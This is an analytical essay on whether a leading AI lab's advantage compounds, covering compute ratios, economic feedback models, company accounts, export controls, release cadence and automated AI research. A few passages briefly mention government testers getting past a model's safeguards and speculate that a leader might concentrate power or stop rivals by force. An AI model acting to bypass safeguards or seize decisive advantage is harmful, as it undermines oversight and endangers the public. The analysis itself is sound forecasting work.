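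The comparison is rough because many of the best Chinese models came from other companies, such as Alibaba, a cloud provider that probably has much more compute than MiniMax or Zhipu. But comparing a single pair of models gives a similar result. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with a tenth of the computation OpenAI used for o1, though it calls the o1 figure speculative. R1 was one to four months behind o1 rather than 17.

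The rule assumes that both labs use their compute equally well and that neither learns from the other. If the true compute ratio is about ten, something else helps the Chinese labs as much as a fourfold or fivefold increase in compute would, and copying is the obvious candidate. Epoch AI's "weak guess" is that training on the outputs of stronger models narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold but doesn't close it.

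Epoch AI nevertheless concludes that compute is the biggest factor in determining which companies can compete at the frontier. Labs with little compute could in principle make up for it with better ideas. They have a strong incentive to find efficient methods, and a failed gamble costs them less because their training runs are smaller. But finding efficient methods takes experiments, which need compute. Some of the best ideas, such as the Transformer (the network design behind today's language models), also save more at larger scale. Rich labs can hire better researchers, too. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for lower prices in China. Modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google.

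These arguments are good reasons to expect a lag, but they don't imply that it will grow. Epoch AI itself suspects that the overall ratio between American and Chinese compute has changed little, and that this is why the capability gap has changed little. The rule does predict a steady gap when the ratio is constant, but the evidence for a constant ratio is thin. Epoch AI lacks good data on total compute budgets over time, and the gap in the compute used to train individual models has widened somewhat.

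Compute also fails to explain the order among the richest companies, although a lab seems to need a great deal of it to be at the frontier. Google has almost as much AI chip capacity as Microsoft and Amazon combined, according to Second Thoughts, yet the essay counted it among the companies that could not keep pace. That judgment was premature, since Google led a major index again in the autumn. xAI built two enormous data centres, Colossus 1 and 2, at record speed, then handed Colossus 1 to Anthropic because xAI could not make use of it.

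### When a lead pays for itself

So far we have taken the compute ratio as given. But a leader might be able to raise it, because better models bring in more revenue, which can buy more compute. If this feedback loop is strong enough, both the ratio and the lag keep rising.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, examines when a feedback loop of this kind runs away. It models two economies, a leader and a follower, in a future where AI can do any human job. The leader has a "decisive economic advantage" when feedback keeps widening its lead until no policy available to the follower can restore the balance in time to matter.

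The model tracks the leader's advantage in technology (Δx), in how widely AI is in use (Δz) and in hardware (Δh), all on logarithmic scales. Once any temporary head start has faded, and while there is enough hardware for everyone, the advantages change each year as follows:

- technology: λ_x·Δx + β·Δz
- deployment: λ_z·Δz + ρ·Δx
- hardware: λ_h·Δh + μ·Δy

The three λ terms describe how each gap changes by itself. If λ_x is −0.14, the technology gap halves every five years as the follower catches up. The other terms connect the gaps. Wide use produces data and experience that improve the technology (β), better technology leads to wider use (ρ), and the leader's income advantage, Δy, pays for hardware (μ). The model also includes ordinary capital, such as factories and equipment, which determines how quickly better technology raises income.

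With plentiful hardware, the economies converge if

λ_x + λ_z < 0 and λ_x·λ_z > β·ρ.

The lead dies out only if the gaps close faster than they widen each other. If the technology and deployment gaps would each close at 20 percent a year on their own, the product on the left is 0.04. When β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead dies out. When both are 0.3, their product is 0.09 and any lead, however small, grows without limit. Slow capital investment delays this growth but cannot prevent it.

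When hardware is scarce, deployment can grow only as fast as hardware does. The loop then runs from income to hardware, from there to deployment and on to technology. With fast capital investment, the lead grows without limit if

β·μ > λ_x·(λ_h + μ).

If the technology and hardware gaps each close at 20 percent a year and μ is 0.1, the lead keeps growing for any β above 0.2. A shortage of chips can therefore protect a leader that has the income to buy more of them. The lead also keeps growing whenever λ_x is positive, because better AI then speeds up AI research enough to widen the technology gap by itself.

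Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with different values for these terms. In 39 to 62 percent of the runs, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment, the leader's income was at least 100 times the follower's after 20 years. Only 20 to 24 percent converged. The blog version of *Decisive Economic Advantage* gives a median of about 10 years to reach the 100-fold gap when the technology gap was self-reinforcing, and about 14.5 years when it was not.

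These percentages are weak evidence of how likely a runaway lead is. Sytsma drew λ_x evenly from the range −0.30 to 0.50, so the technology gap widened by itself in more than 60 percent of the runs. All of those runs diverged, and they produced 96 percent of the 100-fold gaps. No data exist for β and ρ, so Sytsma chose values between 0 and 1. Sytsma does not offer the results as forecasts, and the conditions for convergence are more useful than the percentages.

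To describe labs, the model needs a direct link from hardware to technology. In its current form, more chips improve the technology only through wider use, whereas a lab benefits from more chips mainly by doing more research. Adding the link would make a runaway lead easier to achieve.

Catching up is also probably much faster between labs than between economies. The simulations close the technology gap by at most about 2.5 percent a month, while the copying rate in the first section's example, based on Gan's scenario, was about 13 percent a month. With λ_x at that level and the deployment gap still closing at 20 percent a year, β and ρ would both have to exceed about 0.57, rather than 0.2, for a lead to keep growing. Sytsma adds that if followers catch up faster as they fall further behind, the gap may become very large but will stop growing.

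### What the companies' accounts show

Anthropic's accounts, which it published in October 2026 before its planned stock market listing, show how quickly the loop between revenue and compute can strengthen. Its revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). In the first half of 2026, revenue was $16.3 billion. Anthropic earned $0.40 for each dollar it spent on compute in early 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. It made its first operating profit that quarter, close to $1 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

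Until then, investors had paid for most of the growth. Anthropic had an operating loss of $8.06 billion in 2025, spending about $2.75 for every dollar of revenue. OpenAI's ratio was similar that year, with costs of $34 billion and revenue of $13.07 billion. Those figures come from leaked accounts cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

OpenAI therefore had nearly three times Anthropic's revenue in 2025 and 2.7 times its costs. If the ratio of their research compute was similar and stayed constant, the rule would put Anthropic seven to ten months behind. Anthropic was five to six months behind in September 2025 and had caught up by June 2026. Total costs are a rough proxy for research compute, but this is still hard to reconcile with a loop in which the company that earns more extends its lead.

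Investors weaken the loop by paying for expected future revenue, which lets a promising lab buy compute before it has the sales to pay for it. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and may invest up to $20 billion more, Google has committed up to $40 billion, and Anthropic's stock market listing could raise as much as $100 billion. Google can also raise large sums for its own models. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (June 2026) reported Google's plan to raise $80 billion for AI infrastructure and warned that Anthropic's lead could be fleeting.

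Some of a leader's revenue also goes to its competitors. Anthropic has promised to pay Google about $114.5 billion and Amazon at least $110 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years. Google develops its own frontier models, so Anthropic's revenue helps finance a rival's data centres. Close to half of OpenAI's 2025 costs went to Microsoft, which also sells computing power to Anthropic.

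The loop is also slow, because Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it. A surge of revenue from a model this summer buys chips that arrive late next year, and by then another lab may be ahead. A company can get chips sooner if a competitor has some to spare, as Anthropic did when it took over xAI's data centre.

Estimates of how much compute Anthropic has ordered vary because the company blacked out the total in its filing. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives its figure in the title. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (IBTimes UK, 2026) cites a Reuters figure of at least $518 billion over a decade and a MarketWatch estimate of up to $807 billion, which includes spending that may not happen. According to Reuters, Anthropic must pay about 80 percent of the $518 billion whether or not it uses the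 capacity.

Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver. That is more than twice Anthropic's annualized second-quarter revenue. The contracts give Anthropic far more compute if sales keep growing, but if sales stall, they could force it to cut research, which would weaken its models and reduce sales further.

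### Chips, memory and power

Even a lab with enough money may not find enough chips. Anthropic says its customers have consistently wanted more computing power than it has, so any chip it uses to serve them is unavailable for research. Rental prices for Nvidia's four-year-old H100 chips had been falling but have begun to rise sharply. Second Thoughts cites an analyst's forecast that AI will take most of the world's memory-chip production in 2026 and 69 percent in 2027.

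Data centres also need electricity. In June 2026, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users, as IBTimes UK reports.

Shortages can shorten or lengthen the lag. They stop the richest lab from turning all its money into compute, which limits its compute advantage over rivals. But they also favour labs that signed contracts early, and they slow the growth of compute for everyone, so any given advantage takes more months to match. One estimate from spring 2026, before Anthropic published its accounts, put OpenAI's contracted future data-centre capacity at twice Anthropic's. A twofold advantage in research compute would eventually amount to a lead of five to seven months. Outsiders cannot easily check whether OpenAI still has twice as much capacity under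 contract, because Anthropic did not state its capacity in gigawatts in its filing.

### Export controls

Governments can change the compute ratio directly. The United States restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips, and of the machines that make them, to China. Anthropic's May essay *2028* (2026) argues for tighter restrictions. It cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. According to the essay, Chinese labs have stayed close partly by smuggling chips, renting them in foreign data centres and training on the outputs of American models. US prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models in Southeast Asia, which the rules allow because they cover the sale of chips but not remote access to them.

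Anthropic thinks the US may be able to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it closes these routes. The essay cites a study's estimate that the US would then have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. By the compute rule, that ratio gives a lag of 18 to 24 months, so the forecast is plausible if copying also stops. Blocking chips alone would probably achieve less, since some Chinese labs already have less than a tenth of a leading American lab's compute and the lag is still only about seven months.

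The essay goes further and claims that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage", because more compute allows more experiments. The rule already includes those experiments. They help explain why there is a lag, but they make it grow only if the compute ratio keeps rising or if better AI speeds up the leader's research more than the follower's. Anthropic also stands to benefit from tighter controls, which would hold back companies that compete with it.

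Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, replied in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in his newsletter, ChinAI. He objects most strongly to the assumption that the next two years will decide the contest. He studied more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies and found that they took decades to spread through economies and armed forces. If AI takes even ten years to affect national power, he argues, a lead in 2028 is worth less and the harms of the controls matter more. The controls may push China to build its own advanced chip industry, which would make later controls useless, and they make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety.

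Ding's main argument is about what a lead is worth, so he could be right even if the controls lengthen the lag for a few years. His case is weaker if AI soon speeds up its own development, a possibility he discusses only briefly. It is also unclear how much the controls add to China's efforts to make its own chips. Second Thoughts points out that China already forbids companies to use imported chips where domestic ones are available, even if those are worse. Epoch AI considers it unlikely that the gap will narrow much in the next two or three years but is less sure about the longer term.

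In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to AI models for the first time. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because users might be able to bypass the models' safeguards against cyberattacks. Lawfare reports that Anthropic withdrew the models for everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality quickly enough. The next day Zhipu, now called Z.ai, released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 and advertised it as available across borders. Restricting a model makes it harder to copy but reduces the revenue that pays for the leader's compute.

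## The length of a research cycle

Two labs with the same compute can progress at different speeds if one gets from an idea to a finished model sooner. That lab starts its next round of work sooner, with a better model and newer results to build on. How much this adds to a lead depends on whether shorter cycles bring smaller improvements.

### From an idea to a model in use

A cycle starts with an idea, such as a new way to reward a model for correct reasoning. Researchers write the code and try it on small models, where a failure wastes little computing time, then on larger ones, because some methods that help a small model do nothing for a big one. If the idea still works, the lab includes it in a large training run, in which the model learns from an enormous amount of text and other data. Next comes post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions, use tools and work through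 hard problems. The lab and outside testers then look for faults and dangerous abilities. Finally, the lab releases the model, and users find problems that the testers missed.

Labs rarely publish how long each step takes, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5's final training run lasted 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024. OpenAI released the model on 27 February 2025, about nine months after the run began and five months after it ended. Those nine months don't include the experiments that led up to the run.

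A lab can also apply new post-training to a model it already has, which takes much less computation than training a new one. Epoch AI presumes that OpenAI built o1 and its other early reasoning models on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, using 1 to 30 percent as much computation as it took to train those models. On the ECI, o1 scored 13 points above the best version of GPT-4o, while GPT-4.5 scored only 8 points above it despite its long training run. A good new idea can therefore improve a model substantially without another large training run.

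Feedback from users takes weeks. In November 2026, *AI #195*, by the blogger Zvi, reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI, but that users' first reactions were unpromising. Two weeks later, *AI #197* concluded that the model was intelligent but had become worse in many practical ways.

### What faster coding shortens

According to SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026), engineers at Anthropic use Claude Code to write training and testing software for the next Claude, and OpenAI uses its coding tool, Codex, similarly. Faster coding shortens some steps of the cycle a lot and others hardly at all.

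| Step | What takes the time | What faster coding changes |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing ideas | Judgement, and results from the last cycle | Little |
| Small experiments | Writing code, waiting for chips, running trials | Less time writing and debugging |
| Large training run | The amount of computation and the number of chips | Very little, apart from fewer crashes |
| Post-training | Building practice tasks and graders, then training on them | Quicker building |
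| Testing | Automated tests, outside testers, government review | Quicker automated tests |
| Release and feedback | Product work, then weeks of use by customers | Quicker product work |

Suppose a four-month cycle includes one month of coding. If coding becomes twice as fast, the cycle takes three and a half months. If it becomes instant, the cycle still takes three.

Faster coding also helps a lab use its chips better. Denain and Wu (2026) explain in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that chips do less useful work during experiments than during final training runs, because they sit idle between trials, when jobs fail and while researchers debug. A lab that shortens those pauses can run more experiments on the same hardware. AI systems that choose and interpret experiments could shorten other steps in the research cycle.

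### Three months against four

Suppose two labs start level, and each research cycle adds five points on the ECI. One lab finishes a cycle every three months and the other every four. After 24 months the faster lab has finished eight cycles and the slower one six. The faster lab finished its sixth cycle in month 18, so the calendar lag is six months. The capability gap is two cycles, or ten points. If the faster lab stopped there, the slower one would need two more cycles to draw level, so the catch-up time is eight months.

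With cycles of p months at the faster lab and q at the slower one, the lag after t months is

t(1 − p/q).

Here that is t/4, so the lag grows by three months every year.

This lead grows linearly rather than compounding. The faster lab progresses more quickly because its cycles are shorter, and its cycles would be just as short if it were behind. If the labs swapped cycle lengths after two years, they would be level again two years later. The lead would compound only if being ahead shortened the leader's cycles further or made each one more productive.

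The example also assumes that a cycle adds the same amount however long it lasts. If a three-month cycle adds only three-quarters as much as a four-month one, both labs gain 15 points a year and the lag doesn't grow at all. The faster lab just makes the same progress in smaller steps. There are cases in between. If the gain from a cycle is proportional to its length to the power s, the lag is

t(1 − (p/q)^(1−s)).

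Equal gains correspond to s = 0 and proportional gains to s = 1. With s = 0.5, the lag after two years is 3.2 months.

Compute makes it harder for a lab to keep extending its lead through shorter cycles. If every cycle takes the same amount of computation, a lab with three-month cycles needs a third more compute than one with four-month cycles. If each step up takes more computation than the last, the faster lab also reaches the steps that need more computation earlier, when it has had less time to add chips, so its cycles get longer until both labs move at the same pace. By the compute rule in the previous section, a lab with a third more compute eventually leads by only two to three months. For the lead to keep growing, the faster lab needs some other lasting advantage, such as better tools or quicker decisions.

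### More releases, about the same progress

Labs now release models much more often. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) dates 67 flagship releases by seven labs from March 2023 to July 2026. The average gap between one release and the next, by any of the seven, fell from 38 days in 2023 to 8 in 2026. Much of that drop came from more labs starting to release models, but OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up too.

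If shorter gaps meant faster research, each lab's yearly gain on the ECI should have risen. Each gain below is the lab's best score at the end of a year minus its best a year earlier, based on Epoch AI's September 2026 data. The 2026 gains run to 13 August and are scaled up to a full year.

| Lab | Year | Days between releases | Index gain per year | Gain per release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | 103 | 16.5 | 4.7 |
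| OpenAI | 2025 | 52 | 12.4 | 1.8 |
| OpenAI | 2026 | 35 | 10.8 | 1.0 |
| Anthropic | 2024 | 116 | 13.2 | 4.2 |
| Anthropic | 2025 | 55 | 15.7 | 2.4 |
| Anthropic | 2026 | 29 | 20.3 | 1.6 |

OpenAI and Anthropic both roughly halved the time between releases from 2024 to 2025. If each release had added as many points as before, OpenAI would have gained about 33 points in 2025 and Anthropic 28. Instead, OpenAI's yearly gain fell by a quarter from 2024 and Anthropic's rose by about a fifth. Their average gain went from about 15 points to 14, while Google gained 18 points in each year. Scores are uncertain by several points, so each lab's change could be noise, but a doubling would be easy to see. In 2025, at least, the extra releases mostly divided the same progress into smaller steps.

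The evidence for 2026 is less clear. OpenAI's figure includes 16 weeks after GPT-5.5 Pro came out in which no new OpenAI model beat it. Between GPT-5.2 Pro in December and GPT-5.5 Pro in April, OpenAI progressed at 18 points a year. Anthropic's acceleration is harder to dismiss, because its pace was already about 19 points a year before Claude Fable 5 came out. But Anthropic was also catching up with OpenAI, and it spent nearly four times as much on compute as a year earlier, so shorter cycles are only one possible explanation.

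The frontier's acceleration, which Epoch AI dates to April 2024, also came before most of the increase in releases. OpenAI and Anthropic were still releasing models every three to four months at the time. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, so a new method is a better explanation than shorter cycles.

Frequent releases can also make progress look faster than it is. Epoch AI checks for this by drawing a sloping line between record scores instead of holding each score flat until a new model beats it. If a lab improves by 15 points a year and releases a model every four months, its newest public model is two months old on average, or 2.5 points below what the lab could release. With monthly releases, the shortfall is only 0.6 points. Switching to monthly releases therefore gives the lab a one-time gain of about two points in its average public score, which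 shortens its measured lag by a month and a half.

Some people see the increase in releases as a sign that AI has started to improve itself. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, wrote in June 2026 that labs with even slightly self-improving AI should release products faster, and that only Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to be doing so. SwiftAlerts tested this by counting major new models but not minor updates. Anthropic's yearly rate had roughly tripled to six and OpenAI's had more than doubled to five. SwiftAlerts acknowledges that more money, better management or a decision to release more often could produce the same pattern. Gains in capability are a better test, and apart from Anthropic's in 2026, they give Mollick's idea little support.

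Release counts also depend heavily on which models are included. Segreto finds that Google released models less often in 2026, while SwiftAlerts describes a sprint by Google that spring. Both leave out Muse Spark when they say that Meta had released no frontier model since Llama 4. Release dates can also be unclear. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon about two weeks after its predecessor, Argon, but Zvi pointed out in *AI #192* that nobody outside Google could use Carbon yet.

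A lab works on several models at once, so the time between its releases isn't the length of a research cycle. OpenAI released o1-mini, o1 and o3-mini in the nine months between the start of GPT-4.5's training run and its release. A lab can release models more often by running more projects at once, or by releasing intermediate versions it would once have kept to itself. Segreto thinks part of the recent increase came from labs no longer saving their improvements for an annual flagship, a change they can make only once.

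### Why equal labs take turns in first place

The Decoder reported that the median stay at the top of the ECI was about seven weeks. Labs of equal ability could produce this figure. Suppose three labs improve at the same steady pace and each releases a model every 21 weeks, staggered so that a new model comes out every seven weeks. Each new model reflects seven more weeks of progress than the current leader, so it takes first place and keeps it until the next release seven weeks later.

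If progress is 14 points a year, each new leader is 1.9 points ahead of the last. A lab about to release a model looks 14 weeks and 3.8 points behind, even though that model is as good as anything its rivals have.

Staggered releases can explain how often the lead changes, but not who holds it. If three equal labs staggered their releases, every change in the top model would be from one company to another, and each company would lead a third of the time. On the real index, only about half of the changes were between companies, and OpenAI led on about 80 percent of the days. More frequent releases don't explain OpenAI's lead, since Anthropic released models at similar intervals.

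A modest head start might explain OpenAI's share of the time in the lead. If one of the three labs is between 7 and 14 weeks ahead of the others, the next lab's release doesn't overtake it but the one after that does, so the lab with the head start leads two-thirds of the time. If it is more than 14 weeks ahead, it always leads. OpenAI's share is between two-thirds and all of the time, so a head start of around 14 weeks would be enough to explain it. A shorter one would be enough if labs release more often than every 21 weeks.

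### What keeps cycles from getting shorter

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, according to Epoch AI's estimate. The final training runs of the models it released cost only about a tenth of that, and GPT-4.5 probably accounted for most of it. The rest went on experiments, artificial training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. (The budget comes from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so it includes a forecast for the last quarter.)

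Denain and Wu found that final training runs took 12 and 23 percent of research compute spending at Z.ai and MiniMax, respectively. Faster coding doesn't help much if researchers then have to wait for chips to test their code. To run the same experiments in half the time, a lab needs about twice the compute, unless its chips were often idle.

Progress may also be getting more expensive. OpenAI's research compute spending was on course to reach about $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI, while its gain on the index fell. Each point cost about $300 million in 2024 and $730 million in 2025. The comparison is rough because one year's spending partly pays for the next year's models, and 2024 included the jump to reasoning models. But if the cost of a point keeps rising, labs will need ever more compute to keep their cycles short without accepting smaller gains.

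Labs can shorten a cycle by training less. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks a larger training effort would have taken OpenAI longer, and that OpenAI probably decided against it because of competition. GPT-5 still made a large gain, scoring 12 points higher than GPT-4.5.

Getting more chips takes much longer than a research cycle. Epoch AI estimates that a lab needs about half a year to buy tens of thousands of chips, one to two years to build a data centre for more, and two to three years if the site also needs a large power plant. A new chip factory takes four to five years. Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait. Epoch AI expected this to slow the growth of compute, delaying a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to 2035. OpenAI's budget doesn't show a slowdown yet. Epoch AI reports that the company has committed to spending about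 $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, whereas the forecast assumed growth of 2.2-fold a year.

xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, at least eight months faster than is typical for a project of that size. But getting the chips early shortened only one step, and xAI still needed research that could make good use of them.

Safety testing is partly outside a lab's control. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute got around the model's safeguards on every kind of request it tried, with only six hours of expert work. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but the institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity* reports that OpenAI got clearance from the US government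 before releasing GPT-5.6 in July, and faster coding can't do much to speed up a government's decision.

How far testing sets a lab back in the race depends on whether researchers can use a new model internally while testers examine it. If they can, two extra months of testing add two months to the lab's public lag, once. If they have to wait, the two months are added to every cycle. A four-month cycle then takes six months, and if each cycle brings equal gains, the lab falls another four months behind each year.

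## AI systems that do AI research

An AI system that could choose, run and interpret its own experiments would help build a successor that was better at all three. Most arguments that a lead will compound depend on this feedback loop.

Experts disagree about how far AI will automate AI research. Some think full automation is on the way, while others see a mundane extension of existing software tools, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop hosted by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Even a powerful feedback loop, in which AI systems help build better ones, wouldn't settle whether a leading lab's advantage compounds, because its followers can have one too.

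### Doublings that get shorter or longer

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the loop with a toy model. A lab has a fixed stock of chips that can at first run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AI researchers.

What happens next depends on how much harder the next doubling is. Suppose it takes six papers, and the one after that takes 18. The three doublings then take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the next doubling takes only three papers and the one after that 4.5, the times are 2 months, 1.5 months and just over a month. Each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, so in theory an infinite number of them would fit into eight months. In practice, physical limits would slow progress well before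 that.

Forethought expresses the difficulty as a single number, r, which is how many times software doubles when the cumulative amount of research doubles. "Software" here means everything except the chips, including algorithms, training data and the tools around a model. If S is the level of software and R the cumulative research, S grows as R^r. Each doubling of S therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. But by then there are twice as many AI researchers, so the time per doubling changes by a factor of

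2^(1/r − 1).

When r = 1, the factor is 1 and software doubles at regular intervals. The value of r is about 0.63 in the example that fizzles and about 1.7 in the explosive one.

Software can still improve very quickly for a year when r is below 1. Forethought supposes that the first doubling after full automation takes a month. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, and software still improves about 30-fold in a bit under a year. Forethought thinks this is somewhat similar to today's total progress, including progress from new chips. With r = 3, each doubling takes 63 percent as long as the last, so the next three take 19, 12 and 7.6 days, and the whole series would end in less than three months.

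Researchers estimate r by comparing past gains in efficiency with the growth in the number of people working on them. Epoch AI's central estimates, which Forethought collects, are 1.4 for image recognition, 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for solvers of logic problems. The image-recognition figure, which Forethought considers the most relevant, could be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.4. Forethought adjusts upwards for improvements that efficiency figures miss, such as new capabilities, and its best guess is 1 to 4. In its work on types of intelligence explosion, Forethought also cites a separate estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and puts the chance that the software loop would accelerate by itself at about 50 percent.

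### Whether the loop needs more chips

The historical estimates of r come from decades in which computing power grew quickly. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from the additional chips, which let them run more and larger experiments. With a fixed stock of chips, a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results. Forethought therefore lowers its best guess for r to between 0.5 and 2, a range with 1 well inside it.

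In Transformer's 2025 article *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, called limited compute the strongest objection to a software explosion. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the startup Mechanize, went further in the same article. He thought automating research effort would be useful but would not drive enormous progress by itself.

Forethought responds that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. AI researchers could also find bugs before a run starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear. Small experiments can sometimes replace large ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute.

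This answer is weaker if the best ideas help only large models. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that algorithms for the first stage of training have improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. They give an extreme example of what this could mean. Let A be algorithmic efficiency and T training compute, and suppose capability is

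min(A, T) × T.

If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 has no effect until the lab gets more chips. Cunningham and colleagues also offer a more hopeful explanation, which is that labs knew they would soon have more compute and so had little reason to look for algorithms that worked well without it. Attempts to measure how easily research labour can replace experimental compute have been inconclusive, so the objection remains open.

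Training time also slows progress, because each generation of models must finish months of training before it can help build the next. But labs can use part of each efficiency gain to train faster. After a 30-fold gain, for example, a lab could cut training time to a third and still use ten times as much effective compute. Forethought therefore expects retraining to delay an intelligence explosion rather than prevent it. As training runs get shorter, a follower that stays six months behind falls more generations behind.

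### What the loop does to the lag

If each lab's speed f(c) depends only on its own AI's capability c, the follower passes every capability level as fast as the leader did. The general rule in the first section then implies that the follower's lag never changes. This is true for any f, including one that rises explosively.

In Forethought's toy model, each doubling of a lab's software level takes three-quarters as long as the last. If the follower automates its research six months after the leader, the leader's software has by then doubled almost five times, to nearly 32 times its starting level. Six weeks later, the follower is still six months behind, but the leader has completed almost ten doublings and the follower hasn't finished its first.

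If r is below 1, the gap in doublings shrinks instead. With r = 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, the leader is almost four doublings ahead when the follower starts, but only about two ahead four months later. So r determines whether the capability gap widens but doesn't affect the lag. Evidence that r is above 1 therefore supports very fast progress, but not the compounding model.

The lag shrinks if the labs also get more chips over time. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed rises with its square root, so research capacity doubles every year. A lab's speed is then f(c) × 2^(t/12), with t in months. Getting from one level to another takes a fixed amount of research work. The follower does that work later, when labs get more done each month, so it needs less time than the leader did.

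Suppose the follower reaches the leader's month-0 level in month 6. For the level that the leader reaches in month t, the follower's lag τ satisfies

2^((t + τ)/12) − 2^(t/12) = 2^(6/12) − 1,

because the work separating the two labs stays the same. Solving for the lag gives

τ = 12 · log₂(1 + 0.414 / 2^(t/12)).

The lag is six months for the leader's month-0 level, 3.3 months for the level it reaches after a year and 1.7 months for the level it reaches after two. (Starting instead from a date on which the calendar lag is six months, it is 2.7 months a year later and 1.3 months after two years.)

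The capability gap can widen even as the lag shrinks. Gan assumes that research becomes ten times as productive over an 18-month takeoff. If two labs have equal compute and neither copies the other, the gap then grows about sixfold during the takeoff, while the lag falls from six months to 2.4.

A follower with less compute than the leader falls further behind. If it has half the leader's compute at every level, and research speed goes with the square root of compute, it moves at 1/√2, or 71 percent, of the leader's speed. Progress that takes the leader 18 months takes the follower 18 × √2, or about 25.5 months. That adds about seven and a half months to the lag, so a follower that started six months behind ends up more than 13 months behind.

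This assumes that neither lab adds chips along the way. The table below compares fixed and growing compute for two labs that start the same 18-month stretch on the same day. The last column follows from the rule in the compute section that a constant compute ratio leads to a constant lag.

| Leader's compute advantage | Lag at the end, fixed compute | Lag at the end, compute doubling every six months | Eventual lag if growth continues |
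|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 7.5 months | 4 months | 6 months |
| 3 times | 13 months | 7 months | 9.5 months |
| 10 times | 39 months | 15 months | 20 months |

The rule still holds with the feedback loop because the loop raises research productivity equally for labs at the same level. When compute is growing, a follower that has half the leader's chips and starts the stretch six months late also finishes it six months late. The growth in its chips during the delay exactly makes up for having fewer than the leader.

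A very fast takeoff leaves little time for the lag to change. If the leader covers the same stretch of progress in two months instead of 18, a follower with half the compute needs 2.8 months, so its lag grows by less than a month. New chips won't make much difference either, since compute grows by only about a quarter in two months. But each month of lag matters more in a faster takeoff, because more progress happens in that month.

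### From a small lead to a decisive one

Some forecasters expect a small lead to become decisive once AI does the research. Forethought thinks a software-only explosion would most likely happen first in the United States, with power strongly concentrated among the owners of AI chips and algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues write that companies with relatively similar technical skill could end up far apart in capability and power. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested in January 2025 that a temporary American lead over China could become durable, because AI systems will eventually help to make smarter ones.

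Like Bostrom's argument, the predictions by Forethought and by Cunningham and colleagues require fast progress but not a growing lag. A lasting advantage is harder to get from the feedback loop alone. When the leader approaches a limit and slows down, the follower is still improving quickly, and it reaches the same level six months later. The leader is far more capable than anyone else for about six months, and whether it keeps that advantage depends on what it does in that time. It might, for example, buy up chips or stop its rivals by force.

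We can only guess how soon the leader would slow down. Forethought estimates that software could become about a trillion times more efficient before it reaches physical limits, but this estimate is very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues think shorter "growth spurts" are likely, because AI will be better at improving some parts of model training than others. If a training run consists of two processes that cost the same, making one free only halves the total cost. Progress then stalls until AI can improve the other process too. A leader that had such a spurt would open a large gap, and its followers would close much of it when they had the same spurt.

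The gap might also widen in only some fields. Cunningham and colleagues think rapid acceleration is more likely in work that a computer can check, such as software and mathematics, than across the whole economy. A lab could then be far ahead at improving algorithms but have an ordinary lead at everything else.

The best-known story of a compounding lead is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors published in 2025. In it, competitors trail a fictional company called OpenBrain by a few months, and the authors expected the gaps to widen as the advantage of access to the best models compounded. One critic objected that real labs were much closer together and would stay close, because researchers change jobs, talk to one another and publish results.

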